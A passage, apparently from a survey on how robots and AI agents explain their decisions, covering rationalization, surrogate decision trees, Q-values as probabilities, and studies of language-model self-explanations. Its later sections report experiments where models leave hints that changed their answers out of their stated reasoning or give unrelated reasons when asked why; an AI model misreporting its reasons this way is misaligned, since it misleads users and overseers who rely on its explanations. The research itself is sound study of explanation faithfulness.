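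The robot makes this comparison only after someone asks a question, so its answer is also a reconstruction. But the comparison uses the same rules and priorities that determined the original plan, whereas the Frogger network uses none of the agent's values. A listener who dislikes the answer can suppose that a rule did not exist, hear what the robot would then have done, and order it to make the change. The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how its world works and that nothing happens by chance, and it requires the person to phrase questions in particular ways.

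### The two arguments

The case for explanations in human terms can be put like this:

1. An explanation should help the user understand the robot and work with it.
2. An accurate account of the robot's computation is too technical to help someone without training.
3. People explain their own actions without full access to the causes, and those explanations still help their listeners.
4. A robot's explanation can help in the same way if it resembles what a person would say.
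5. So a robot should give untrained users such explanations, whether or not they match its computation.

Arnold and colleagues argue differently:

1. People act on a robot's explanations, because they take them as a guide to what it will do next and what it would do in other circumstances.
2. They can rely on an explanation for this only if it accurately represents the robot's causes, purposes and norms.
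3. A rationalization has no necessary connection to any of these.
4. So a social robot should not explain itself by rationalizing.

Both sides want the explanation to serve the listener. Arnold and colleagues reject the claim that accurate accounts are too technical, and offer their shopping robot's short answers as a counterexample. Ehsan and colleagues admit that a rationalization may not match the agent's decision process, but they think an explanation can be useful without being accurate, as long as it gives some insight. Kühn and Birk would dispute the assumption about how people use explanations, because their users want to judge a finished plan and have little interest in predicting the planner.

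Frogger is evidence against the claim that accurate explanations are too technical. People can't interpret the agent's values, but its window has only 49 squares, including the frog's. A program could replay the move as Debrief does, clearing the other 48 one at a time. If the frog would have gone forward with the car in front removed, the agent can truthfully say, "I went right because of the car in front of me." This takes 48 table lookups, so the need for a quick answer isn't much of an obstacle either. Like Debrief, the test misses both reasons when either alone would have produced the move. Some of the altered boards may also never have come up in training, which would make their stored values meaningless. The test would be much harder to run on a robot with a camera and a large network, where the case for rationalization is stronger.

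The comparison with people also has a weakness. When a person says she stepped aside to avoid a truck, her listener can assume that she saw the truck and didn't want to be hit. These assumptions hold for nearly everyone, so even an invented reason leaves the listener with roughly the right expectations. The Frogger agent, however, may have had no truck in its window. A listener who applies the same assumptions to the agent will expect it to avoid trucks it can't detect.

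### A teacher and a bystander

The participants in the Frogger studies watched videos and compared answers. None of them had to correct the agent, although some imagined doing so.

A teacher does have to correct it. Take the household robot that put a plastic cup on the top shelf after mistaking it for glass. A network that has learned from people's remarks in kitchens would probably not mention glass, because a person holding the cup could tell that it was plastic. It might produce "I wanted to keep the counter clear," which is a common reason for putting things on high shelves. The teacher clears some space on the counter, and the robot puts the next plastic cup on the top shelf as well. Rationalization is at its worst when the robot has made a mistake that no person would make, which is when the teacher most needs the true reason. (Experiments on what teachers gain from accurate answers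 come later.)

A bystander who only wants reassurance seems to need much less from an explanation, provided she doesn't act on it. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor to recalculate its route, and a visitor asks why it stopped. "I'm letting you pass" is a quick and friendly answer, but it is false, and if she believes it she may step in front of the robot just as it sets off again. A visitor watching from behind a glass door would lose little by the same falsehood, so for her a rationalization is enough.

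A robot may not need to invent a reason. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a hospital robot could simply announce, "This is for the fourth floor." They accept that in some joint tasks people need to predict a robot more than they need an explanation. They conclude that explanation matters less in those tasks, not that a looser kind of explanation is acceptable. However, the Frogger participants were less satisfied with a robot that only stated its actions without giving reasons.

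Reassurance can also be the wrong response. Arnold and colleagues describe a patrol robot on a boardwalk near Los Angeles. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police. The buttons did not work for this, and the robot continued on its way, advising people not to litter. The bystander needed to know at once that the robot could not call for help, and reassuring her would have made things worse by keeping her from looking for a phone.

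### Would a label be enough?

If listeners mistake a robot's rationalization for a report of how it chose its action, the robot could tell them which one it is giving. RIETO already comes close. It presents a rule and, on request, the textbook behind it, and the rule is sound advice whether or not the planner used it. If RIETO introduced the rule with "The textbook recommends this," nobody could fairly call the answer deceptive.

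The Frogger sentences are harder to label because they are in the first person and give motives. "I needed to move to the right to avoid them" is a claim about the agent. An honest introduction would be something like "A person who made this move might have said", but that would remove most of what appealed to participants. By 2019, Ehsan and colleagues had replaced "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older word suggests making excuses. The new term may sound more favourable, but it gives listeners less warning that the explanation may not state the agent's actual reasons.

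Listeners may also ignore a label. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) discusses a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched a robot display its Q-values as it moved. Nobody told them what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with an AI background associated numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to act on them later, while the others thought the robot was intelligent because they could not understand it. The study did not test labels, but people who read so much into unexplained numbers may well read too much into a fluent sentence with a disclaimer.

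The numbers were the agent's real values, and the researchers had shown them in good faith. Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended effects explainability pitfalls, as distinct from dark patterns, designs that trick people on purpose. The result is evidence that exposing part of the computation is not enough to inform people, but it does not show that rationalizations are safer. Ehsan and Riedl warn that someone could turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by manipulating the numbers. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) adds that a company could combine explanations with data on its users' biases to win trust that the system does not deserve. A network trained to produce satisfying reasons would suit such a company well, because the reasons would not have to be true.

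Even if a teacher reads and believes a label, it only stops her from acting on a false reason and does not give her the true one. Ehsan and Riedl go further than labelling. They propose designs that make users reflect on an explanation before accepting it, for example by prompting them with what-if scenarios, and training that teaches designers and users to recognize pitfalls.

A what-if question can also test a rationalization, provided that the robot answers it by replaying the decision. If the Frogger network produces a sentence about a car in front, a program could remove that car and look up the agent's move before showing the sentence to the teacher. If the agent would still have moved right, the program would discard the sentence and try another. Human remarks would then supply candidate reasons in familiar words, as large language models now do more fluently, and the program would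 use the agent's own values to choose which reasons the teacher hears.

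## Explaining a trained policy through a simpler model

Suppose a household robot learns where to put cups by trial and reward. It tries a shelf, earns one point if the cup survives the day, and adjusts its estimate of how much reward that shelf brings. If the robot moves its estimate 30% of the way toward each new result, one success raises an estimate of 0.5 for the top shelf to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. The new estimate would be the same whether the cup survived because of where it stood, because nobody touched it, or by luck. If a neural network produces the estimates, the same success slightly changes many of the network's weights.

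When the teacher asks "Why the top shelf?", this robot has only estimated rewards to draw on, like the Frogger agent, and no rule it can state. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) also reject such estimates as explanations for people without training. A common alternative is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to the policy's choices and take reasons from that. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of checks that ends in an action.

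### How closely a tree can match a policy

To fit a tree, an algorithm needs a list of situations and the action that the policy chose in each. It looks for the check that best separates the actions, splits the list accordingly, and repeats this on each part. Fidelity is the share of situations in which the finished tree chooses the same action as the policy. If π is the policy, τ the tree, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the situations in the test,

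fidelity = (1/*n*) × Σ [τ(*s*ᵢ) = π(*s*ᵢ)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. (Moore and Paris used the same word for accuracy about a system's reasoning, which is a much stronger requirement.)

The simpler model's fidelity score depends on the situations in the test. If the robot puts 95% of the test cups on the bottom shelf, a decision tree that always predicts "bottom" has a fidelity of 95%, but it can't explain why the robot puts the other cups on the top shelf.

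A simpler model can match a policy exactly if someone can list every situation the policy may face. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a procedure that builds a decision tree by splitting the situations until all those at the end of each branch have the same action. The tree may be too large to read. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, analyse this trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, and find that it becomes easier if the simpler model has to cover only cases near the one being explained.

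### From a path in the tree to a sentence

Xi-Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combine a decision tree with a language model. Their method needs only a record of what the agent observed and did, so it works for any kind of policy. In their main test, a simulated medic and engineer search a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic rescues them. To explain one of their moves, the method goes through three steps:

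1. It fits a decision tree to the agent's policy. Some of the training situations come from runs in which the tree itself chooses the moves, because a tree that has seen only the original policy's runs would have no data about the situations that its own mistakes lead to. This step happens once per agent.
2. It follows the tree from the top to the chosen action and lists every check along the way. This list is the path.
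3. It gives a language model the path and the action, along with a description of the game, an account of what the list means, and three examples with explanations by a human expert. The language model then writes the explanation.

In one of the expert's examples, the engineer moves east. The path lists 32 facts. Most are about which rooms have no rubble or don't contain the engineer, and two are about rooms that do have rubble. In the explanation, the expert mentions only the nearer of those two rooms and suggests that the engineer is going there to clear it.

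This is sensible, but the path contains no purpose and no ranking of the 32 facts, so the expert supplied both, as the language model has to do. Xi-Jia and colleagues accept that a tree does not model causes, and use the path to infer what the agent may intend.

### What the tests found

Xi-Jia and colleagues tested the explanations on agents whose policies they had written by hand. "Search" agents explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else. The researchers therefore knew each agent's real strategy, which makes this a better test than comparing explanations with what people would have said. But the test doesn't show how well the method works for a policy that an agent has learned by trial and reward.

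A human expert judged 20 explanations by the language model GPT-4 for each kind of situation. The table compares explanations based on the tree's path with two alternatives. In one, GPT-4 received a sample of the agent's past observations and moves, and in the other it received neither.

| Agent and situation | What the explanation had to get right | With the path | With past moves | With neither |
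|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, where a Rescue agent would make the same move | Strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Same | Exact goal | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, goal several moves away | Strategy | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Same | Exact goal | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Rescue, goal several moves away | Strategy | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Same | Exact goal | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Fixed | Strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent in a disaster zone was trying to rescue people. The Frogger rationalizations had the same weakness. Including the path corrected this assumption for Search and Fixed agents, but helped much less with details. People could usually believe an explanation that a Search agent was exploring, but should have doubted any specific room given as its destination.

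Xi-Jia and colleagues also counted hallucinations, false information that the language model presented as fact. They were less frequent in every category when the model was given the path. Giving GPT-4 the agent's past moves sometimes produced more hallucinations than giving it nothing, apparently because it answered more cautiously when it had little information.

Users can't be expected to catch the inventions that remain. In one study, 29 participants, mostly students, marked anything in the explanations that they thought was false, but their marks had no significant relation to where the false statements were. Explanations based on the path helped them predict an agent's next move more than explanations based on past moves, a plain list of the path's checks, or no explanation. But when asked which explanations were more helpful, they did not significantly prefer those based on the path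 to those based on past moves. Some said in interviews that they liked an explanation even though it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been right for another agent.

A model can also predict an agent's move correctly without identifying the reason for it. For the Fixed agents, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly in 65% of cases when given the past moves, but never identified why the agent would make it. It had detected that the agent kept going north and south. When given the path, it predicted 40% of moves correctly and identified the reason for 25%.

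The trees matched the policies in 83% to 100% of cases in the rescue game, 78% in a version of Pacman, and 75% in a game where an agent has to find a red ball. The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action, so in the last game it would give none for about one move in four.

### Same action, different reason

Suppose a tree agrees with a robot's policy in 90% of situations, and a language model describes the tree's path correctly in 95%. Out of 1,000 choices, the tree gets 100 wrong and the language model misdescribes 50. If these never coincide, 150 choices have one fault or the other. At least 850 therefore have neither, or in general

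P(both right) ≥ 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85.

The share of choices with neither kind of error would be 85.5% if the two kinds were independent, and 90% if every wrong description fell on a choice that the tree also got wrong. If the robot stays silent whenever the tree disagrees with the policy, it gives 900 answers, and at least 850 of those (94%) describe the tree's path correctly.

In each of these 850 cases, the sentence matches the tree and the tree matches the action. This doesn't show that the policy used the reason in the sentence, so all 850 answers could be unfaithful.

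For example, suppose every glass cup in the teacher's kitchen has a blue rim and every china cup has a plain one. The robot has learned to put cups with blue rims on the top shelf, and its policy does not respond to the material. The tree-fitting algorithm receives both the rim color and the material of each cup. Both features separate the cups equally well, so the algorithm may split on either, and here it splits on the material.

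| Cup | Policy, which uses the rim | Tree, which uses the material |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, blue rim | Top shelf | Top shelf |
| China, plain rim | Bottom shelf | Bottom shelf |
| Glass, plain rim | Bottom shelf | Top shelf |
| China, blue rim | Top shelf | Bottom shelf |

The kitchen contains only the first two kinds of cup, so the tree's fidelity is 100%. The answer "Because it is glass" is still unfaithful, because the robot would have put a china cup with a blue rim in the same place. Collecting more data in this kitchen wouldn't reveal the error. The teacher would have to buy a plain drinking glass, or someone would have to change one feature in the robot's input without changing the other.

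*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that such mix-ups are common because variables in real data tend to be correlated. It describes these explanations as summary statistics of a model's predictions. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. A model may use a feature that people would forbid, while the explanation reproduces all the model's decisions using acceptable features that carry the same information.

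Xi-Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to show the actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, as when people predict a pet's behaviour from a rough idea of what it wants. That seems reasonable for predicting an agent in familiar surroundings. But a teacher who wants to correct the robot will often change something, and then the rim and the material no longer occur together.

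*The Secrets of Machine Learning* also points out that an explanation that matched a model completely would make the original model unnecessary. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) needs no separate explanatory model because it keeps the policy itself as a single decision tree throughout training. The path through the tree therefore records the checks that produced the action rather than imitating them. Like Rosie's rules, though, the tree cannot explain labels such as "glass" that come from a classifier.

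### Action values as chances of success

Another approach translates the robot's own reward estimates (its action values, or Q-values) into a quantity that people understand, without using a surrogate. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which people watched a small humanoid robot, Nao, cross a floor toward a table. When asked why it had not gone right, the robot could answer with the Q-values, 0.621 for going right and 0.744 for going left, or with the probability of reaching the table, 89.7% for going right and 95.8% for going left.

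Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues had proposed three ways to get such a probability:

- The robot remembers every attempt and divides the number of times an action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times it took that action. This needs a lot of memory.
- It learns a second table of estimates alongside the Q-values. These "P-values" estimate success directly.
- It converts the Q-value with a formula, which needs no extra memory.

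For a robot whose actions always have their intended effect, the formula is

*P* = ½ log₁₀(*Q*/*R*) + 1,

where *R* is the reward for finishing the task, and the robot cuts off results below 0 or above 1. With *R* = 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives 89.7%, as in the survey. A Q-value of 0.744 gives 93.6%, so the survey's 95.8% doesn't fit.

Cruz and colleagues compared the second and third methods with the robot's remembered successes in a simulated version of the task. The formula's mean squared error was below 0.01, so it was typically off by less than 10 percentage points. The learned P-values did worse, with errors of 0.011 to 0.018. In one case they were slightly further from the remembered successes than a control with added random noise.

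These figures measure how accurate the probabilities are, not how well they explain the robot's choice. The formula has an advantage as an explanation because it gives a higher probability to the action with the higher Q-value, except where it cuts results off at 0 or 1. It therefore preserves the comparison the robot uses to choose.

However, it's misleading to call the result a probability. The robot discounts later rewards, in this case by 10% per step, so Q-values shrink with distance from the goal. Each extra step lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points, even if nothing can go wrong. A robot that always reaches its goal would report a 0% chance of success from 44 steps away.

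The P-values have the opposite problem. They don't discount, so they are closer to probabilities, but Cruz and colleagues state that the robot chooses its actions using the Q-values and uses the P-values only for explanation. Suppose one route takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes six steps and never fails. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure, and a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are about 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the robot prefers the short route. If its teacher asks why it didn't take the long one, an answer based on the P-values would be "Because this way has a 90% chance of success and that way has 100%." Those numbers are right, but the answer leaves out the reason the robot chose the short route, which is that it discounts delayed rewards.

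Neither version shows the teacher which features of the situation mattered. For example, "Because the top shelf has a 90% chance of success" does not mention glass or rims.

People still rated these answers as useful. Cruz and colleagues surveyed 228 people and excluded about a fifth of them for answering too quickly. The 84 participants who knew least about machine learning gave the probabilities an average usefulness rating of 7.56 out of 10 and the Q-values 1.94. The 22 most expert participants gave them 8.36 and 7.33. The survey measured how useful the answers seemed, so participants might have rated a false percentage just as highly.

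### Explaining what the robot has learned

A teacher may also want to know what a robot has learned from its latest mistake. Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, studied a robot that uses decision trees to explain this. In the task, described by Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, a simulated robot enters 45 locations ahead of a person and advises whether to put on protective gear. It has a camera, a microphone and a sensor for dangerous substances, any of which may be faulty, and it learns from its errors how much to rely on them.

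The robot generates a decision tree from its current policy. It explains its advice by reporting the path it took through the tree. For instance, it may say that it considers a place dangerous because its sensor detected traces of chemicals. It explains its learning by comparing the trees from before and after the latest update. In one example, it says that it misjudged the unemployment office and has updated its model, but that it will give the same recommendation if it gets the same readings again. People who received both kinds of explanation made significantly more correct decisions than those who received only the first kind or neither.

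The robot's statement about the same readings is useful because anyone can check it later. But changes in a tree don't always reflect changes in a policy. Suppose the value of recommending gear rises from 0.40 to 0.48 after a mistake, while the value of not recommending it stays at 0.50. The advice stays the same, so the tree does too, and comparing trees can't detect what the robot has learned, even though one more such mistake may reverse the advice.

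The comparison can also show learning that never happened. In the kitchen with the blue-rimmed glasses, the algorithm might use the material on Monday and the rim on Tuesday because the data came in a different order. The robot would then say that it now checks the rim, although its policy had always done so. A robot with as few sensors as Gurney and colleagues' might be able to fit a tree to every possible combination of readings, which would ensure that the tree gives the same advice as the policy. The tree still would not show which of two equivalent checks the policy uses.

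### Reusing the teacher's words

Explanations that use trees or probabilities need someone to choose their vocabulary. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) takes the vocabulary from the instructions the agent received while learning. In its method, Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, the agent uses these instructions to announce what it is about to do. Nobody tells the agent what the instructions mean, so the method assumes that when the agent earned a high reward, it was probably doing what the instruction asked.

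Fukuchi and colleagues tested this in a game where a rocket has to land softly on the left, centre or right of the moon's surface. An instruction of −1 means "fall to the left", 0 means "fall straight down" and +1 means "fall to the right". The agent works out its own descriptions as follows:

1. It keeps the episodes with the highest rewards, such as the top 25%.
2. For each moment in them, it calculates how its situation changed over the next 60 time steps, and sorts these changes into eight groups of similar movements.
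3. It averages the instructions that accompanied each group. If seven of ten movements came with −1 and three with 0, the average is −0.7, or mostly left. It then rescales the averages so that they are comparable across groups.
4. To describe what it will do next, it simulates its current policy for 60 steps, finds the group that the predicted movement belongs to, and reports that group's value.

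The prediction comes from the agent's actual policy rather than from a surrogate that might choose a different action. In the experiment, the prediction was also as accurate as possible because the agent simulated the future with the game's own software, but a robot in a kitchen has no such perfect simulator.

Nine students watched the start of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. Five of them saw the agent's descriptions. Their accuracy differed significantly from the others' in only two landings. In one, the descriptions correctly indicated that the rocket would veer right. In the other, the rocket drifted gently left, but the descriptions stayed near zero and people expected it to fall straight. Most of the groups described movements to the right, so the agent had few ways to describe a slight drift to the left. With so few people and 20 comparisons, one of the two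 differences could easily be due to chance.

For movements, the teacher's words still describe what the policy has learned if it still moves in ways that resemble the old episodes. Step 4 uses the current policy, but the groups and their labels come from earlier training. If the cup robot's teacher used to say "gently" when it lowered cups slowly, and it has since learned to slide them slowly along the counter, the robot may call that "gently" too, while she might call it scraping. *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent* tests an improved version of the method on an agent that keeps training, and reports that descriptions learned from the immature agent remained applicable. This is encouraging, though further training on one task is a milder change than a new lesson from a teacher.

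The labels can also be wrong from the start. If a teacher gives bad advice and the robot earns its reward by ignoring that advice, the method attaches the teacher's word to the opposite movement. The experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem because its instructions came from a simple rule based on the rocket's position, which is more consistent than a real teacher.

The robot's words are even weaker evidence of its reasons. Suppose the teacher said "gently" whenever the robot carried glasses, and the robot learned to slow down in response to the glasses' blue rims. When it announces "I will put this down gently", it correctly predicts its movement. But the teacher will probably take "gently", the word she taught it, to mean that the robot has recognized the glass, and the method has no step that could reveal her mistake.

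## Answers that a language model composes after the robot has acted

Many robots use a language model to turn a request into a plan. The teacher can later ask the same model why the robot acted as it did. The model will nearly always produce a sensible answer, even without a trace, a replay or a surrogate model. Whether the answer is faithful depends largely on what information the model based it on.

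### One sentence, three possible sources

Suppose a teacher asks her robot for a mug. A red mug and a blue one stand on the counter, and the robot brings the blue one. When she asks why, it answers, "Because the red one was dirty." The language model could have arrived at this sentence in three ways:

- From a log. The robot's vision software labelled the red mug as dirty, and the log contains that label and the time when the gripper closed on the blue mug. The language model joined the two entries with "because".
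- From reasoning text. Before the robot moved, the language model wrote that the red mug looked dirty and that the robot should take the blue one. This text is still in the model's context (the text it receives as input), so it can repeat the reason.
- From a guess. The model has only the information that the robot took the blue mug and left the red one. Dirt is a common reason for not using a mug, so the model offers that.

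The log shows that the robot labelled the red mug as dirty, but it shows that the label affected the robot's choice only if the planner recorded that too. The reasoning text is good evidence only if it influenced the movement, which has to be tested separately. The guess is a rationalization, like the sentences that the Frogger network produced. The teacher hears the same six words in each case, and their source can change over time. If the robot's software clears the reasoning text after each task, the model may repeat its written reason in the evening and have to guess the next morning.

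### What a log can settle

Logs are useful for answering questions about events. *Learning to Live* (2026) describes a robot, the A3 Ultra, that used 24 hours of its own video to answer questions about a day in an office building, including one about a jacket somebody had left behind. The robot's memory consists of written descriptions with times and references to video frames, so it can check the original images, as could anyone who doubted an answer. However, the frames don't show the reasons for the robot's actions, such as why it turned left.

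In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested answers to why-questions on TIAGo, a wheeled home robot that carries objects and messages and recommends pizza recipes. They arranged 20 situations that might need explaining. In one, the robot was plugged into its charger and could not drive. In another, a person refused its request for help. Each situation had three versions of the task and three of the question, which gave 180 questions, ranging from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?"

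The researchers compared three ways of answering. In the simplest, one language model read all the logs. In the second, each of the robot's five modules (such as navigation and planning) had its own explanation program, and a language model merged all five explanations. The third, HEXAR, picked the one module that the question concerned and used only that module's explanation.

| Method | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause and stated nothing false | Average time |
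|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |
| Merge the answers from all modules | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |

Three of the researchers scored the answers without seeing which method had produced them. They had set up the real causes themselves, so they could check each answer against them. When the robot failed to bring a coffee while it was charging, HEXAR correctly answered that charging disables autonomous navigation. The merged answer also gave this cause, but wrongly added that the plan contained a mistake.

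Most of these scores concern events and conditions that got in the robot's way, which can be checked in a log. The charger was a real cause, since the robot could have driven without it. To produce planning errors reliably, Love and colleagues bypassed the planner and inserted faulty plans by hand. An answer could correctly report that the plan lacked a step, but the test could not show whether the system can explain why a planner leaves one out. Only the pizza recommendation required the robot to explain an ordinary choice between options.

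Language models do much worse when they have to work out reasons. In the behaviour-tree experiments by Love and colleagues, two language models named the right variable in only 6% to 53% of runs. The weaker one was phi4, which also runs in HEXAR. When asked for a single reason, phi4 cited a nonexistent variable in 188 of its 190 usable answers. Some invented names were close to real ones ("UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement"), but others, such as "CompletionStatus", matched nothing in the robot. The larger DeepSeek-R1 model invented variables far less often. The tasks differ too much to compare these success rates directly with the 73% in the table, but finding a recorded failure in a log is easier than working out which of many recorded facts a decision depended on.

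A language model that has no record of the robot's reasons has to infer them from the situation, so it must at least understand the situation. Gross and Spieker tested this in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), using seven small simulated worlds, including a slippery frozen lake with holes and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. They asked language models questions such as which move was best or whether the goal was still reachable. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities for every situation, supplied the correct answers. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a very small one did worse than random guessing.

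Gross and Spieker treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. For example, the explanation "going left risks falling into a hole" may be true of the lake even though the robot went right because it always goes right on that square.

### Influences that the answer leaves out

Researchers can plant an influence on a language model's answer and test whether the model's explanation mentions it. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains the usual design, in which the model answers the same question twice, once with a hint in the prompt and once without. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

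*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models received 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A language model judged that the thinking text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

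Young set out to extend an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which had found acknowledgement rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model became more open.

A teacher usually hears only the answer, not the thinking text. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also found the hint in the thinking but not in the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases.

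Keyword counts and judges can disagree sharply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models acknowledged the professor hint most openly, and only 2.4% of the affected cases left the professor out altogether. Young's judge credited 53.9% of such cases, because it checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor, not only whether it mentioned him. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to using mentions as the test at all. A model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning, and its reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

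Some influences are harder for a model to leave out of its reasoning text than others. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares hints that state the answer with hints from which the model must calculate it. Across eleven models, the reasoning text remained informative when using the hint took computation. By analogy, a robot's reasoning text may be more likely to show how it fitted three errands in before lunch than that it slightly preferred the nearest mug.

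In these tests, nobody asked the model to explain its answer. Not mentioning a hint is less serious than giving a false reason to someone who asks for the true one.

### When somebody asks the model why

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in this example. The researchers then planted a reason for omitting that item in the model's own thinking text, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason, so the planted text clearly influenced the answers.

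The researchers then asked the models, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" When the planted reason was reasonable, Qwen3-8B gave it in 14.2% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3% and Qwen3-235B in 70.9%. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 17.9%. In the other replies, the models typically gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

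The rates may be somewhat too low, because the models seem to have been asked the follow-up question even about lists that still contained the expected item, where it made no sense. DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item in 43.6% of the lists with a reasonable planted reason. If none of its answers about those lists counted as admissions, it gave the planted reason in about 63% of the remaining cases. The same correction raises Qwen3-8B's rate only to about 16%. Even if the robot with the mugs acted on a reason that its language model wrote beforehand, the model may still give the teacher a different one.

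### Explanations that help people predict

Tests with planted hints look for failures, and Mayne and colleagues argue that they become less informative as better models stop falling for hints. Their own test measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

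gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped five predicting models guess its next answer, with gains from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models guessed wrong.

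To test whether this information came from self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the gain was larger with the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. Self-knowledge therefore seems to add something, but a model from another family, given only the case and the answer, can provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

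Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked participants to predict how a language model, presented to them as a "robot", would answer a yes-or-no question after they had seen its answer to a related one. Participants and language-model judges both predicted better when they could read the model's explanation. Explanations written after the answer helped the judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning. They raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average, compared with 30.2 for the reasoning. An explanation may therefore be useful even if the model made it up after answering.

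### Reports of internal states

Recent experiments suggest that language models have some access to the processes that generate their outputs, although Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that they have none. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes did, and named the concept correctly. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which the researchers consider a possible embellishment.

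*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into models during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection. Under some prompts, the models' responses carried information about whether there had been an injection and which concept it was. The models could not have inferred this from their own earlier words, because the text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection.

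*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the report describes the internal state correctly.
- Grounding: changing the state would change the report.
- Internality: the model does not infer the state from what it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the report comes from a representation of the state itself, and is not just the state translated directly into words.

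A robot can give a faithful answer without introspection. If it reads from a reliable trace that the glass rule decided where a cup went, its answer does not meet the internality condition but gives the teacher the information she wants. Introspection may also not be enough for a faithful answer. These experiments show that models can sometimes detect a planted concept, but to explain why the robot chose a particular mug, its language model would have to detect the concept "dirty" and establish that this concept affected the choice.

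### The model that talks and the network that moves

In most of these tests, the model that gave the explanation had also made the decision. In many robots, a separate network produces the movements. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes this division in three vision-language-action models, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, with two formulas:

*g* = *E*(*o*, *s*, *ℓ*) and *A* ~ *D*(· | *g*).

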